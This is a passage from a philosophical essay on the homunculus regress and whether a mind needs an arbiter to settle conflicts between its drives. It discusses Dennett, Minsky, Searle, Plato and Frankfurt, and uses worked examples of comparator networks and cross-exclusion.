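Fodor came back to Ryle in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he used computers to explain how a regress of rules can end. As Tanney describes it, a computer translates a program into its machine language, but it doesn't translate the machine language into anything else. Engineers built it so that each instruction in that language directly causes the right operation. If the brain is similar, it can apply some of its rules without consulting further rules, because its physical workings carry them out.

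Tanney defends Ryle against this, arguing that even if Fodor can stop the regress, he has given us no reason to believe in the inner operations. Fodor concedes that an act can be rational without any deliberation behind it, as it might be for angels who are rational by reflex. He claims only that humans and other earthly creatures need something like deliberation in practice. Tanney answers that if deliberation isn't part of what makes an act rational, we have no reason to look for a mechanism that stands in for it. A Martian who wondered how a penny can buy things would waste his time studying it in a laboratory, because its purchasing power depends on banks and an economy. She thinks psychologists who look inside the skull for the source of rational action may be making the same mistake. On her view, Dennett's ever stupider homunculi show at most that inner mechanical operations are possible.

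The homunculus objection, however, is that any arbiter leads to an endless series, so one possible arbiter that doesn't is enough to refute it. Only experiments can show whether any brain resembles the seven comparators. The comparison with the penny also seems wrong for the eight-drive creature. Other people's standards may help determine whether its behaviour counts as rational, but a creature alone on an island would still either eat or lie down, and which it did would depend on what was going on inside it.

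Tanney also argues that a machine doesn't really follow rules. To follow a recipe, you have to consult it and apply it, and you can get either step wrong. A machine built to do what a rule requires can break down, but it can't misread the rule. If anyone is following rules, she says, it's the designer. This is awkward for Fodor, who wanted the brain to contain rules that guide it. The comparators avoid this problem because they contain no rules, but Tanney's point about the designer still applies to them. A comparator that passes on the 6 instead of the 7 has gone wrong only relative to the network's purpose, which nothing in the network determines.

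The philosopher John Searle denies that the lowest parts compute anything by themselves. On his view, a voltage in a wire stands for the number 7 only if someone treats it that way. Nizami quotes him as saying that without the homunculus "there is no computation, just an electronic circuit". If Searle is right, Dennett's adders add only because an observer interprets their voltages as numbers, so even the stupidest homunculi depend on an intelligent one.

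Even if Searle is right, we can describe the network as a circuit without treating its voltages as numbers. Hunger puts seven volts on one wire, rest puts six on another, and the circuit connects the wire with the higher voltage to the next stage. This needs no observer, just as the heavier pan of a pair of scales goes down whether or not anyone is watching. The creature goes to the kitchen, but if rest had put eight volts on its wire, the creature would have gone to bed. We wanted to explain how one drive controls the body while the other seven don't, and a circuit can bring that about whether or not we call it a computer. Searle's claim is a bigger problem for people who think that having a mind consists in running the right program.

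### Whether only a person can decide

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to describing the parts in psychological words. As Figdor explains, they think words like "decide" and "believe" have meanings that apply to people, not to parts of people, so saying that a piece of brain decides something is nonsense, not merely false. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Dennett replied that he gives the parts only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these abilities.

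That answer is too vague to be much use on its own, since it leaves open how much of deciding remains in a hemi-demi-semi-decision. We don't need it for the comparators, because we can replace "the comparator decides between two bids" with "the comparator passes on the larger bid" and lose nothing. This suggests a way to use Bennett and Hacker's complaint as a test, even if they are wrong about meaning. The decomposition is complete if we can replace every psychological verb at the lowest level in this way, and unfinished if one has to stay, as in "the evaluator judges what matters most".

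Their criticism also bears on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes the dilemma this creates for him. If Dennett relies on a distinction between psychological and non-psychological terms, he can look like a dualist, and if he ignores it, he gets an infinite regress. She thinks the solution lies in how the intentional stance relates to the design stance, which means predicting a thing from what its parts are meant to do. The creature shows how the two can fit together. We can say that its arbiter wants the neediest drive to win, or that seven comparators each pass on the larger bid. Both descriptions predict the trip to the kitchen, and the second explains why the first works.

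Nizami rejects this approach. He says that a homunculus by definition has the same abilities as whatever contains it, so Attneave and Dennett have redefined the homunculus instead of removing it. But we can accept his definition and still avoid the regress, which arose because the arbiter had the full ability. If the comparators are too simple to be homunculi, the network contains none.

Nizami also objects that neurons can't sit inside other neurons as the little men sit inside one another. The comparators aren't nested either, since they lie side by side and pass signals along. He considers a similar arrangement in an army, where platoons belong to companies but the soldiers all stand next to each other on the parade ground. He doubts that such a hierarchy could replace the nested homunculi, each of which depends for its instructions on all those inside it. But that dependence made the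 series endless, and a decomposition doesn't need to preserve it.

He also complains that Dennett puts the stupidest homunculi deepest in the brain, where many scientists expect the most sophisticated processing. The comparators show how this could work. The last one selects the winning bid, but it is no more sophisticated than the first four, because the others have already eliminated six of the eight bids.

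Nizami makes a stronger point when he cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who wrote in 1980 that nobody knew how to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional. By "intentional" he meant real psychological states, such as wanting and knowing. Nizami adds that a homunculus that can only say yes or no is still doing something that whole people do. This addition doesn't prove much, since things that aren't people can also do some of what people do. But Margolis's point does limit what the comparators explain. They explain how the strongest of eight drives gets control of the body, but not how anything could understand its hunger as a reason to eat. If weighing considerations includes that understanding, the comparators don't fully explain it.

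Nizami himself proposes that abilities such as comparing and interpreting emerge from the activity of an enormous number of neurons. In a modest sense, finding the highest of eight bids also emerges from the comparators, since they do it together and none does it alone, but we can explain how they do it. Without such an explanation, "it emerges" would fit any ability equally well, as would Minsky's Self.

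### Parts that share an ability with the whole

Figdor makes the opposite complaint, that Dennett and his allies worry too much about parts that resemble the whole. She points out that in other sciences, parts and wholes often have the same ability without anyone objecting. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. We're willing to say that both rotate because we know roughly what rotating is from ballerinas and spinning tops, and we have equations for determining what counts as rotating.

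Figdor thinks psychology now has equations of this kind for some mental abilities. One example is the drift-diffusion model of decisions, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Suppose someone has to press a key to say whether a blurry picture shows a house or a face. According to the model, they respond when the evidence reaches a threshold. We can picture the evidence as a running total that starts at 0, goes up with each bit of evidence for a face and goes down with each bit for a house. They press "face" at +10 and "house" at −10. If the experimenter tells them to hurry, they might respond at +5 or −5 instead, which makes them faster but more often wrong. Researchers later used the same model to study decisions in fruit flies. Figdor concludes that if a part of the brain fits the model too, we can say it makes decisions, in the same way that we say a nucleus rotates.

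The condition that each part must do less than the whole seems too strict. Suppose hunger contains a small contest of its own, between something sweet and something salty, and a single comparator settles it. Hunger would then be doing on a small scale what the whole creature does, and there would be nothing wrong with saying so. An ability can recur at one or more lower levels, provided that the series eventually reaches parts that don't have it.

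But repeating the ability doesn't explain it. Figdor herself cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that the rotation of nuclei doesn't help explain what rotating is in general. Likewise, an arbiter that already acts as one doesn't explain what acting as one is. Figdor accepts that such explanations are incomplete until someone describes the mechanism at each level. In the drift-diffusion model, that mechanism adds to a total and checks it against a threshold, much like Dennett's adders and comparators.

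### When the regress about competence ends

Whether a decomposition ends the regress depends on which ability we want to explain. Seven comparators are enough if the arbiter's job was to find the highest bid. But if it was to choose sensibly, we would also have to decompose the drives that make the bids and explain how the bids came to share a scale. People who think Dennett's answer is trivial may have a different job in mind from those who think it's hopeless.

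The bottom level might also be lower than it first appears. Dennett came to think he had stopped one step too early, because neurons compete with one another and aren't as obedient as he had imagined. Gessell and De Brigard worry that if neurons have aims of their own, the parts we find by working up from neurons may not match the parts we find by working down from abilities like memory. That would make the decomposition harder, but it wouldn't bring back the regress, since Dennett still expects the proteins inside a neuron to be mindless.

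An unexplained part doesn't necessarily create a regress. Suppose we understand the comparators and the hunger gauge, but not how the safety drive distinguishes a burglar from a cat. That is a serious gap, but it isn't a regress, because distinguishing burglars from cats is a different ability from settling conflicts between drives. There would be a regress if we could explain the safety drive's bid only by saying that something inside that drive considers everything the creature needs and judges what matters most.

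## The case for unity without an arbiter

The seven comparators show that an arbiter can be stupid. A bolder answer to the homunculus objection is that a mind doesn't even need a stupid arbiter, because its parts can settle their conflicts by acting directly on one another. This denies premise 1 of the regress argument, that conflicting parts need an arbiter to act as one. Minsky and Dennett defended versions of this answer.

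Minsky's version came out of robotics. According to Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert built a robot in the late 1960s that used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. No single method worked, even for recognising a block, and they came to think that intelligence requires many different kinds of process. The usual view in AI was closer to that of Allen Newell, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" exploring its goals. Minsky's parts were much smaller than personalities, each about as complicated as a short piece of a computer program.

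### How a quarrel ends without a ruling

Minsky's main example is a child playing with blocks. A part called Builder adds blocks to a tower, and another called Wrecker knocks towers down. Both belong to Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals inside a larger part called Play. Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Suppose the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder.

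Builder and Wrecker are too simple to negotiate, and no arbiter decides between them. Instead, the longer they conflict, the weaker Play-with-Blocks, the part above them, becomes against the parts for playing with dolls and animals. Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. If the conflict continues, Play, the part above Play-with-Blocks, also weakens, and Eat or Sleep takes over.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose Play has a strength of 8 and Eat has a strength of 3, which rises by 1 every ten minutes as the child gets hungrier. Without a quarrel, Eat catches up with Play after fifty minutes. If the quarrel weakens Play by 1 every minute, Eat catches up in less than five minutes. The child then wanders off to find a biscuit, even though nothing in the child has decided whether the tower was high enough.

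The quarrel no longer controls the body, but it may continue. Minsky says that a part can keep working after it loses control, so a child who has gone to bed may still be building towers in its head. Wrecker may also cause one last kick as the child leaves, since a kick takes little time and Play is no longer holding Wrecker back.

In the regress, the creature couldn't act until every conflict inside its arbiters had ended. Under this principle, control of the body passes to something else when a conflict is unsettled, so the creature never gets stuck. But the principle favours easy projects, because difficult ones probably involve more internal conflict and so lose control more often. Minsky thinks this fits our experience, because once something goes wrong in our work, the slightest distraction can pull us away. That is some evidence for the principle, though an arbiter that gave up quickly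 on difficult projects would produce the same behaviour.

The principle also doesn't apply at the top level. Builder and Wrecker can weaken Play-with-Blocks, but Eat, Play and Sleep have nothing above them to weaken. A contest between those three ends because hunger and tiredness grow until one wins. Minsky asks whether every mind must have a topmost centre of control and answers, "Not necessarily," which allows that some minds might have one. He says people settle some conflicts by appealing to a superior, but other conflicts never end. He also allows that larger parts might be clever enough to bargain, so that Wrecker waits for one more block in return for a louder crash.

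### Parts that use each other

In a hierarchy, one part above controls each part, which in turn controls the parts below it. Builder controls Add, which controls Find, Get and Put, and so on down to the muscles. Even here, being a boss is relative, because Add is Find's boss and Builder's subordinate. Builder isn't much of an executive either, since it carries out fixed steps, makes no plans and can't deal with accidents.

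Some jobs don't fit a hierarchy. Suppose the child sees a pile that could be two blocks or three, because the front one hides whatever is behind it. Move, the part that controls the arm, could push the front block aside so that See, the part responsible for vision, can count the blocks. But Move needs See to check that nothing is in the arm's way. Each depends on the other, so neither can be permanently in charge of the other. Minsky calls this kind of arrangement a heterarchy.

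See and Move don't get stuck waiting for each other the way A1 waited for A2, because checking the arm's path is a different job from counting the blocks, and See can do it without Move's help. See only needs a temporary memory so that it can go back to the blocks afterwards. See and Move can each direct the other for as long as a job lasts because See isn't inside Move. The arbiters in the regress couldn't form a loop like this because each was inside the one before.

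Heterarchy shows that a well-organised mind doesn't need a part in charge of the others, but it explains less about how conflicts end. See and Move are cooperating, but if Eat needed the arm at the same moment, their cooperation wouldn't determine whether Eat got it.

### What the idea of a Self is for

Although Minsky rejected the remote-control Self as an explanation, he thought that people's ideas about their Selves serve to keep them from changing too quickly. Learning a trade or raising a child takes years and conflicts with almost everything else a person wants during that time. If she could drop such a project whenever another wish was stronger, she would never finish anything.

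Minsky thinks that self-images (beliefs about what we are like) and self-ideals (beliefs about what we ought to be like) help keep a mind unified because they change slowly. He imagines someone who wants a large, expensive house but realizes she would have to save for years. She could try to become thriftier, but she concludes that she isn't that sort of person, so she doesn't rearrange her life around the new wish.

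Minsky comes close to bringing the arbiter back when he says that many-layered agencies, formed in childhood, must settle conflicts between passing wishes and long-term ideals. That sounds like several arbiters. But a slow-changing belief can steady a person without judging anything. A flywheel steadies an engine without any information about which speed is best, so it steadies a bad speed just as well. In the same way, a self-ideal can keep someone in a trade that makes her miserable.

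People also steady themselves in stranger ways. Minsky describes getting bored and sleepy while trying to concentrate on a problem. He imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to keep working for a while, even though such problems never interested Challenger. In Minsky's terms, Work exploited Anger to hold off Sleep.

Minsky thinks one part of the mind has to control another indirectly. If Work could simply switch off Sleep, he would wear out his body, and if it could simply switch on Anger, he would always be fighting. A species that could turn off hunger or pain at will would soon die out. Minsky concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, leaving fantasies as an indirect route. This argument against a supreme arbiter doesn't depend on a regress. If one part could overrule every drive, a single mistake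 about how long food can wait might kill the animal. The argument doesn't apply to an arbiter with limited powers, or to self-control as the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes it, where a person's competing interests bargain with one another.

Work may now look like a homunculus, since it seems to know that thinking about a rival causes anger and that anger prevents sleep. Minsky's general reply is that one part can exploit another by knowing what it does, without knowing how. Work may not need even that much knowledge. Suppose it calls up images at random, and any image followed by wakefulness becomes a little more likely the next time. After enough repetitions, Work would call up Challenger without knowing anything about anger.

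Minsky also came to doubt that Work had acted first. Anger may have been exploiting Work just as much, because solving a problem can hurt an academic rival more than a punch would. In that case, the two parts were supporting each other against a third, and neither was in charge.

These sketches are plausible but have had little testing. Singh wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky had scattered its mechanisms throughout the book. The four-drive program is better evidence that parts can share a body without an arbiter, although it is much simpler than anything Minsky had in mind.

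### From a bureaucracy to shifting coalitions

The homunculi Dennett described in 1978 had fixed jobs and clear lines of reporting. By the time of *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (1989), he was contrasting this organisation with a more opportunistic one, a point he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A top-down designer identifies each job and then fills it, as a university does from the provost down to the teaching assistants. This leaves no idle parts, but it requires foresight, which natural selection doesn't have. Evolution is more like a party organiser who finds a use for whoever turns up.

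Dennett illustrates the difference with artificial neural networks. A network can go on recognising dogs almost as well after researchers disable a unit that is active whenever the subject is dogs, one they may be tempted to call the dog symbol. If they instead keep the units with a clear meaning and disable the ones that look like noise, the network stops working.

A brain might settle conflicts in the same way. It could choose well between food and sleep even if no part of it had that job, and damage to any one part might make its choices only slightly worse. The example shows only that this is possible. Dennett still thought that his pyramid of homunculi had many virtues.

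In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett attacked what he called the Cartesian Theater, an imagined central place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience or boss. He thought that specialised circuits instead form temporary coalitions, with "first one coalition and then another" in charge. In his view, habits that people pick up from their culture and from experimenting on themselves keep these changes of control orderly enough for someone to carry out a project over many months. He called the result a "virtual captain" because the circuits act as if they had a captain, although none of them stays in control for long.

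His clearest example is speech. In a model by the psycholinguist Pim Levelt, speaking begins with a "Conceptualizer", which decides on a message and orders other parts to put it into words. Suppose it decides to insult someone about the size of his feet. If it gives the order in English, it has already composed the sentence, and the other parts have almost nothing to do. If it gives the order in some inner language, we still need to explain how it composed the order. In both cases the Conceptualizer, like the evaluator in the three-box flow chart, still has most of the ability we wanted to explain.

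Dennett says that the idea of a boss in the brain is incoherent, but that the brain still has to divide up the boss's responsibilities somehow. His answer relies heavily on good habits, though he would still have to explain how a habit puts the right coalition in control at the right time. He offered his account only as a hypothesis with some support.

The self may not be an illusion, even if no part of the mind is in charge for long. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares it to an object's centre of gravity, which isn't an atom or any other particle. A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle, and it would be a mistake to look for it with a microscope, but it is still useful for predicting when the ring will tip over. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, Dennett called the self an abstraction,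 like the Equator, and denied that this makes it an illusion. People posit a self, as a single source of meaning and intention, to make sense of someone's complicated behaviour.

Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks Dennett could get more out of comparing the self to a centre of gravity. He proposes a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity, so that the self can stay simple and still be useful in explanations. On either view, though, the self can't settle conflicts between drives. A lorry tips over because of the forces on its parts, and its centre of gravity summarises their effect without adding another force. Saying that a creature has one self can likewise summarise how its drives behave together, but we still need to explain why their behaviour can be summarised so simply.

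### Neurons with something to lose

In 2008, Dennett wrote that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He regretted having called the parts of the mind a committee, because the word suggested an orderly bureaucracy. He also regretted some of what the word "machine" suggested. The parts of a computer get all the electricity they need however well they perform. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that connect well and gain influence in their networks.

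Dennett didn't mean that neurons are conscious, and wrote that if they were, athlete's foot would be conscious too. He also didn't think that all cells compete in this way, since he compared most of the body's cells to sterile worker ants. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), which Gessell and De Brigard quote, he put the mindless bottom level inside the neuron, where the motor proteins and other moving parts "really are motiveless automata".

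Before this change, the homunculi in Dennett's account became more obedient as they became simpler, because they also stopped having anything at stake. Now a part can be too simple to understand hunger and still do better or worse depending on which drive wins. Suppose the seven comparators were neurons, and each got more nourishment the more often it sent the signal "left". A comparator would then benefit from passing on the left-hand bid even when the right-hand one was larger. If its connections changed in ways that got it more nourishment, the network would come to favour hunger, the first drive in the row, without becoming more intelligent.

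Showing that an arbiter's parts are stupid therefore doesn't show that they are neutral. If Dennett is right, premise 3, that an arbiter has conflicting parts of its own, may be true of brains. The regress still ends, but the conflicts go further down than he had thought. Unity would then have to come from competition that happens to serve the whole animal. Dennett calls neurons good team players, unlike cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense, but he doesn't explain in detail what keeps neurons cooperating.

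It is uncertain how much of this is true. In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) asks what neurons would want dopamine for if it is the brain's currency of reward. He suggests that perhaps they use it to grow more branches, which bring more connections, more influence and so more security. Gessell and De Brigard list evidence that neurons aren't simple switches. For example, neurons can release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and some may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. This evidence shows that neurons are complicated, but not that they have interests.

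Gessell and De Brigard worry that networks of neurons may not match up with psychological abilities. Suppose a network, described from the neurons up, predicts whether some property is present, perhaps a certain pattern of movement. Psychologists who start from memory divide it into encoding and retrieving, and their analysis may not include that property at all. The network might help people remember things without being either an encoder or a retriever. Neuroscientists who look for the brain's encoder could then be looking for something that isn't there, or they could find several incompatible ways of matching abilities to networks. De Brigard later said in *Remembering Dan* that treating neurons as having beliefs and goals would jeopardise the decomposition that Dennett's theory needs.

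The objection identifies a real gap, but I don't think the explanation has to fail just because the parts and the whole have different aims. A baker may care only about profit, yet the bakers' pursuit of profit can explain how a city gets its bread, because we can describe how one leads to the other. Dennett would need a similar description of how neurons that compete for influence produce an animal that eats when it's hungry. Without one, "the neurons compete" explains the animal's unity no better than "the Self decides" did.

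### One body

The most direct objection to doing without an arbiter is that a creature has only one body. It can't walk to the kitchen and lie down at the same time, so something has to choose between them. Minsky accepts that an ordinary animal needs a way to select one need at a time, unlike an ant colony, whose many bodies can do different things at once.

In his comment on the philosopher David Spurrett, Dennett admits that his account of selection had been a little cryptic, and he also adopts the "affordance competition hypothesis" of the neuroscientist Paul Cisek. An affordance is an opportunity for action, such as a cup within reach. On Cisek's hypothesis, the brain prepares several possible actions at once and they compete, rather than the brain first deciding what to do and then working out how. Dennett says that this needs a "functional bottleneck", a stage at which the candidates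 really compete, but that the bottleneck probably isn't one place in the brain.

Having one body limits a creature to one action at a time, much as a funnel lets marbles out one at a time without anything choosing their order. But marbles can jam in a funnel, and a creature with one body may likewise fail to act at all. It may also abandon an action too soon to benefit from it, so having one body guarantees less than the objection suggests.

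Minsky shows why it is hard to stick with an action. He describes an animal whose needs compete in a central marketplace, where the highest bid wins control of the body, as with the seven comparators. Suppose food is a mile to the north, water is a mile to the south, hunger bids 7 and thirst bids 6. The animal walks north and eats a few mouthfuls, which lowers hunger's bid to 5.9. Thirst now has the highest bid, so the animal starts walking two miles to the water. After a few sips, hunger is ahead again. The animal spends its life walking back and forth while both needs get worse. It could hold the auction less often, but then it would respond too slowly to emergencies.

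Minsky's solution is cross-exclusion, in which each part sends signals that suppress its competitors. In a simple version, each drive's signal is its need minus twice the other drive's signal, with a minimum of zero. If both signals build up gradually from zero, the drive with the stronger need gets ahead and then silences the other. For example, if hunger's need is 7 and thirst's is 6, hunger ends up sending 7 and thirst sends nothing, because 6 minus 14 is below zero.

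The creature can now finish its meal. When hunger has fallen to 5, thirst is the greater need at 6, but 6 minus 10 is below zero, so thirst sends no signal. It starts to send one only when hunger falls below 3. That signal weakens the signal from hunger, which lets thirst send a stronger one, and thirst soon takes full control. An emergency can also interrupt the meal, because a thirst above 14 would send a signal even with hunger at 7.

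If both needs are exactly 7, each drive can in theory go on sending about 2.33 forever, since 7 minus twice 2.33 is about 2.33. But this balance is unstable. The slightest random change in either signal gives one drive an advantage, which then grows, so the tie breaks without anything having to decide it.

### Whether selection needs a selector

If an arbiter has to be a separate part, then cross-exclusion does an arbiter's job without one. Hunger and thirst settle their conflict by suppressing each other. The suppressing connections could be seen as a separate part, since cutting them would bring back the conflict and leave the drives unharmed, but no component outside the competition receives input from both drives.

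This is partly a matter of words, but the two designs also differ in practice. An engineer could make the comparator creature favour the drive that has waited longest by replacing the network and leaving the drives alone. The cross-exclusion creature has no such component, so she would have to change how the drives affect one another. She also couldn't predict what it will do by examining an arbiter's rule.

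Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, gives another example of control without a controller, the "virtual governor", which he borrows from electrical engineering. A governor keeps a generator running at a steady speed. When engineers link many generators together, the whole system holds its frequency, say 60 cycles per second, more steadily than any one generator could with its own imprecise governor. The generators behave as if one very good governor controlled them all, but the system contains no such governor.

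The linked generators are a good example of order without a central controller, but a poor model of a mind in conflict. They all have the same target, and linking them mainly cancels out their individual errors. Hunger and rest have different targets, so cancelling out their differences might leave the creature neither eating nor resting. Cross-exclusion is the better model because only one drive ends up controlling what the creature does.

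A process without a selector can still be biased. Suppose that the safety drive suppresses every other drive by five times its own signal. A slight fear with a signal of 2 then silences a hunger of 7, and the creature hides under the bed until its hunger passes 10. The creature behaves as if an arbiter preferred safety to food, even though it has no arbiter. To explain that preference, we would need to know why the safety drive's connections are so strong, perhaps because the creature's ancestors had to avoid intruders or predators.

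Cross-exclusion explains how a creature finishes a meal, which takes minutes. Learning a trade takes years, and hunger, tiredness and boredom will interrupt it thousands of times. Something has to bring the person back to the work each time. Minsky's slow-changing ideals and Dennett's good habits might do that, but neither man described them in nearly as much detail as we can describe how hunger suppresses thirst. The case against an arbiter is therefore much weaker for long projects than for choosing between food and water.

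## The case for an arbiter with an aim of its own

A ruling part would be most useful for long projects. If someone learning a trade keeps going back to the workbench for four years, whatever else she wants on a given day, it's natural to think that some part of her cares about the four years as a whole and can hold back her other desires.

The main argument for giving the arbiter an aim is that only a want can restrain another want. An arbiter that wanted nothing could work out that practising is wiser than sleeping, but that conclusion wouldn't move a person unless something in her cared about acting wisely. An arbiter with one simple aim would also escape the regress, since it would have no inner conflict. But philosophers have usually given it aims like living by the truth or acting on good reasons, which are easy to state but may take most of the abilities of a whole person to pursue.

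### Plato's ruling part

In *The Republic*, Plato divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and he argues for the division from cases of conflict. A thirsty man may long to drink and refuse to at the same time. Since the same thing can't do opposite things in the same respect at the same time, one part of him must be urging him to drink while another forbids it. Spirit is the part that gets angry and ashamed, as in Plato's story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them. He was disgusted with himself and covered his eyes, but in the end he ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill.

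Plato argues that reason should rule because it looks after the whole soul. But reason isn't neutral, since each part of the soul has its own desires and pleasures. Reason is "wholly directed to the truth" and cares less than the other parts about money or fame. Annas (1981), in *An Introduction to Plato's Republic*, contrasts this with reason as David Hume understood it, which works out how to satisfy the desires a person already has and adds none of its own. A man could use Hume's kind of reason to plan a week that got him most of what he wanted, but not to judge whether he should want it.

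Plato's example of the difference is a man who cares only about money. He plans shrewdly and keeps his other desires in check, so in Hume's sense his reason works very well. Yet Plato says appetite is on the throne in this man's soul, and reason squats before it like a slave before the Persian king. In the terms used earlier, the man's reason has the competence of an arbiter but not the motive. Klosko's *Plato's Psychology* likewise distinguishes a Humean sense of "rule", in which reason rules almost every human soul, from one in which it rules only the philosopher's.

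Plato's reason may have more than one aim. Annas points out that Plato gives two grounds for its rule, which are hard to reconcile. The first is that reason alone cares for the whole soul, and the second is that the best life is one devoted to reason's own goal, truth. Suppose a philosopher is halfway through a proof at two in the morning. As a lover of truth, her reason wants to finish it, but as the guardian of her whole soul, it wants her to go to bed. Her reason would then have a conflict of its own, and the regress could start again.

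Singpurwalla's *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* suggests how the two might fit together. Someone who loves the truth loves all of it, including the truth about how to live, and wants to live accordingly. That would give reason a single aim. But to send the philosopher to bed at the right time, reason would have to know what a good life for her includes, how much sleep she needs and how much the proof matters tonight, which is nearly everything we wanted the arbiter to explain.

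### Whether Plato's parts are little people

Plato's account of the soul openly invites the homunculus objection. He asks us to imagine a many-headed beast, a smaller lion and a still smaller man, who represents reason, all joined inside the outer shape of a man. He also describes the parts as outwitting each other, agreeing and fighting civil wars. Annas asks how it helps to explain someone's wish to find the truth by saying that he contains a little reasoning part whose main wish is to know the truth.

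Her answer follows Dennett's. Psychologists explain remembering by a short-term memory and a long-term memory, each of which does a single job and seems rather stupid by itself. She thinks appetite is similar, since it can work out how to get a drink but can't consider whether drinking would be wise. She admits that reason is harder to defend, because the more responsibility Plato gives it for the whole soul, the more it resembles a whole person. She replies that the little man and the big man still have different interests, since a person can live in a way that starves his reason. This is true, but the regress came from the arbiter's abilities rather than its interests, and a part with narrower interests than the whole person can be just as clever.

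Appetite can cause a regress too. Singpurwalla reports the objection that if each part has an aim, makes plans and has particular desires, it could conflict with itself and need parts of its own. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, discusses a possible example. A man's reason forbids him to smoke, but his appetite wants a cigarette. Buying cigarettes means a tedious trip to the shop, so his appetite may also want to stay at home.

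Annas's reading lets Plato avoid the regress. She says he can't have meant that every conflict divides the soul, or the soul would have infinitely many parts. Wanting to write a paper and wanting to watch a late film, for example, conflict only because the evening is short. Plato was interested in conflicts between different kinds of motivation, like a craving and a judgement that the craving is bad for you. The smoker's appetite can therefore contain conflicting cravings about the shop without containing a little reason of its own, because the stronger craving can simply win.

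Price himself is more worried about consciousness. If the three parts were separate subjects, a person's mental life should be like that of conjoined triplets, and it isn't. Appetite can't hide its thirst from reason, yet reason doesn't learn about the thirst by being thirsty. Price concludes that it is the person who is thirsty, and that one part of the soul contains the thirst. Singpurwalla also prefers to do without little agents, and suggests that the parts are different ways of forming judgements. A stick in water looks bent, but measuring it shows that it's straight. Similarly, a second drink can look good to someone who has worked out that he shouldn't have it. On her reading both judgements are also desires, so reason can still move a person without being an agent inside him.

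Reason may not always be strong enough to rule. In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, Bobonich argues that Leontius looked at the corpses even though his reason opposed it the whole time. Bobonich also reads Plato's account of the thirsty man as suggesting that the strongest desire always wins. But if reason's desire is one force among several, the person herself seems to make no choice that affects the outcome. Bobonich thinks Plato returned to this problem in the later *Laws*, where Plato seems to let the person intervene in the contest between desires. That would restore the person's role, but a person who intervenes from outside the contest is the arbiter we were trying to explain.

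### Which desire is mine

A person might take part in the contest by siding with one of the desires. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what that involves by describing an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to stay off it. The addict also wants the desire to stay off the drug to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this further desire, which is about the first two, a second-order volition. If the craving wins, it defeats him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which one prevails, so he isn't defeated if his craving wins.

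Not every desire about a desire is a volition in this sense. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to move her to take anything.

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition, though it looks like a small arbiter with an aim, is just another desire, so bringing it into the conflict only adds to the competing desires. Suppose the addict also wishes that he cared less about staying clean. If his second-order volition represents what he himself wants only when this higher desire supports it, the higher desire will need support as well, and so on without end. This regress goes up to higher-order desires, whereas the regress of arbiters goes inward to smaller parts, but in both, each step depends on the next.

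Frankfurt anticipated this. He said a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters quotes Watson's reply that calling a commitment decisive is only refusing to let the series go any higher. Watson thought stopping there was arbitrary.

Frankfurt later admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and he explained it by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check her answer, then check the check, and so on forever. But if she gets the same answer twice and has good reason to think a third attempt would agree, it isn't arbitrary to stop. Likewise, the addict can stop asking whether he really wants to stay clean once he has no doubts left and expects that more thought wouldn't change his mind. In the 1990s Frankfurt simplified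 the idea, saying that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, which means roughly that he has no tendency to change it. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it doesn't need approval from a higher one.

This does seem to end the series, and Peeters agrees, though he argues that it isn't enough to make someone a person. It also takes no intelligence to lack a tendency to change. But a man may lack one because he is exhausted, and then his satisfaction is little evidence of which side he is on. The account also doesn't explain how that side ever wins, since the addict could wholeheartedly favour staying clean and still take the drug every night.

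Watson instead followed Plato in distinguishing what a person values from what he merely wants. A squash player who has just lost badly might want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, without thinking there is anything to be said for it. On this view, a person's values determine which of his conflicting desires he sides with. But something has to work out what is worth doing, all things considered, which was the function of the "evaluator" box in the three-box flow chart. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that people can also feel alienated from their values. A woman might still judge herself by the strict standards of her childhood and wish that she didn't.

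### A motive that joins the better side

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman argues that the usual causal story about action leaves the person out. In that story, a person's desire for something and her belief that a certain action will get it cause an intention, which causes her body to move. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, until they part in anger. Later he realises that his accumulated grievances had already led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution caused his sharp replies. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused his words, as in the usual story, yet he feels that the words came from the resolution and not from him.

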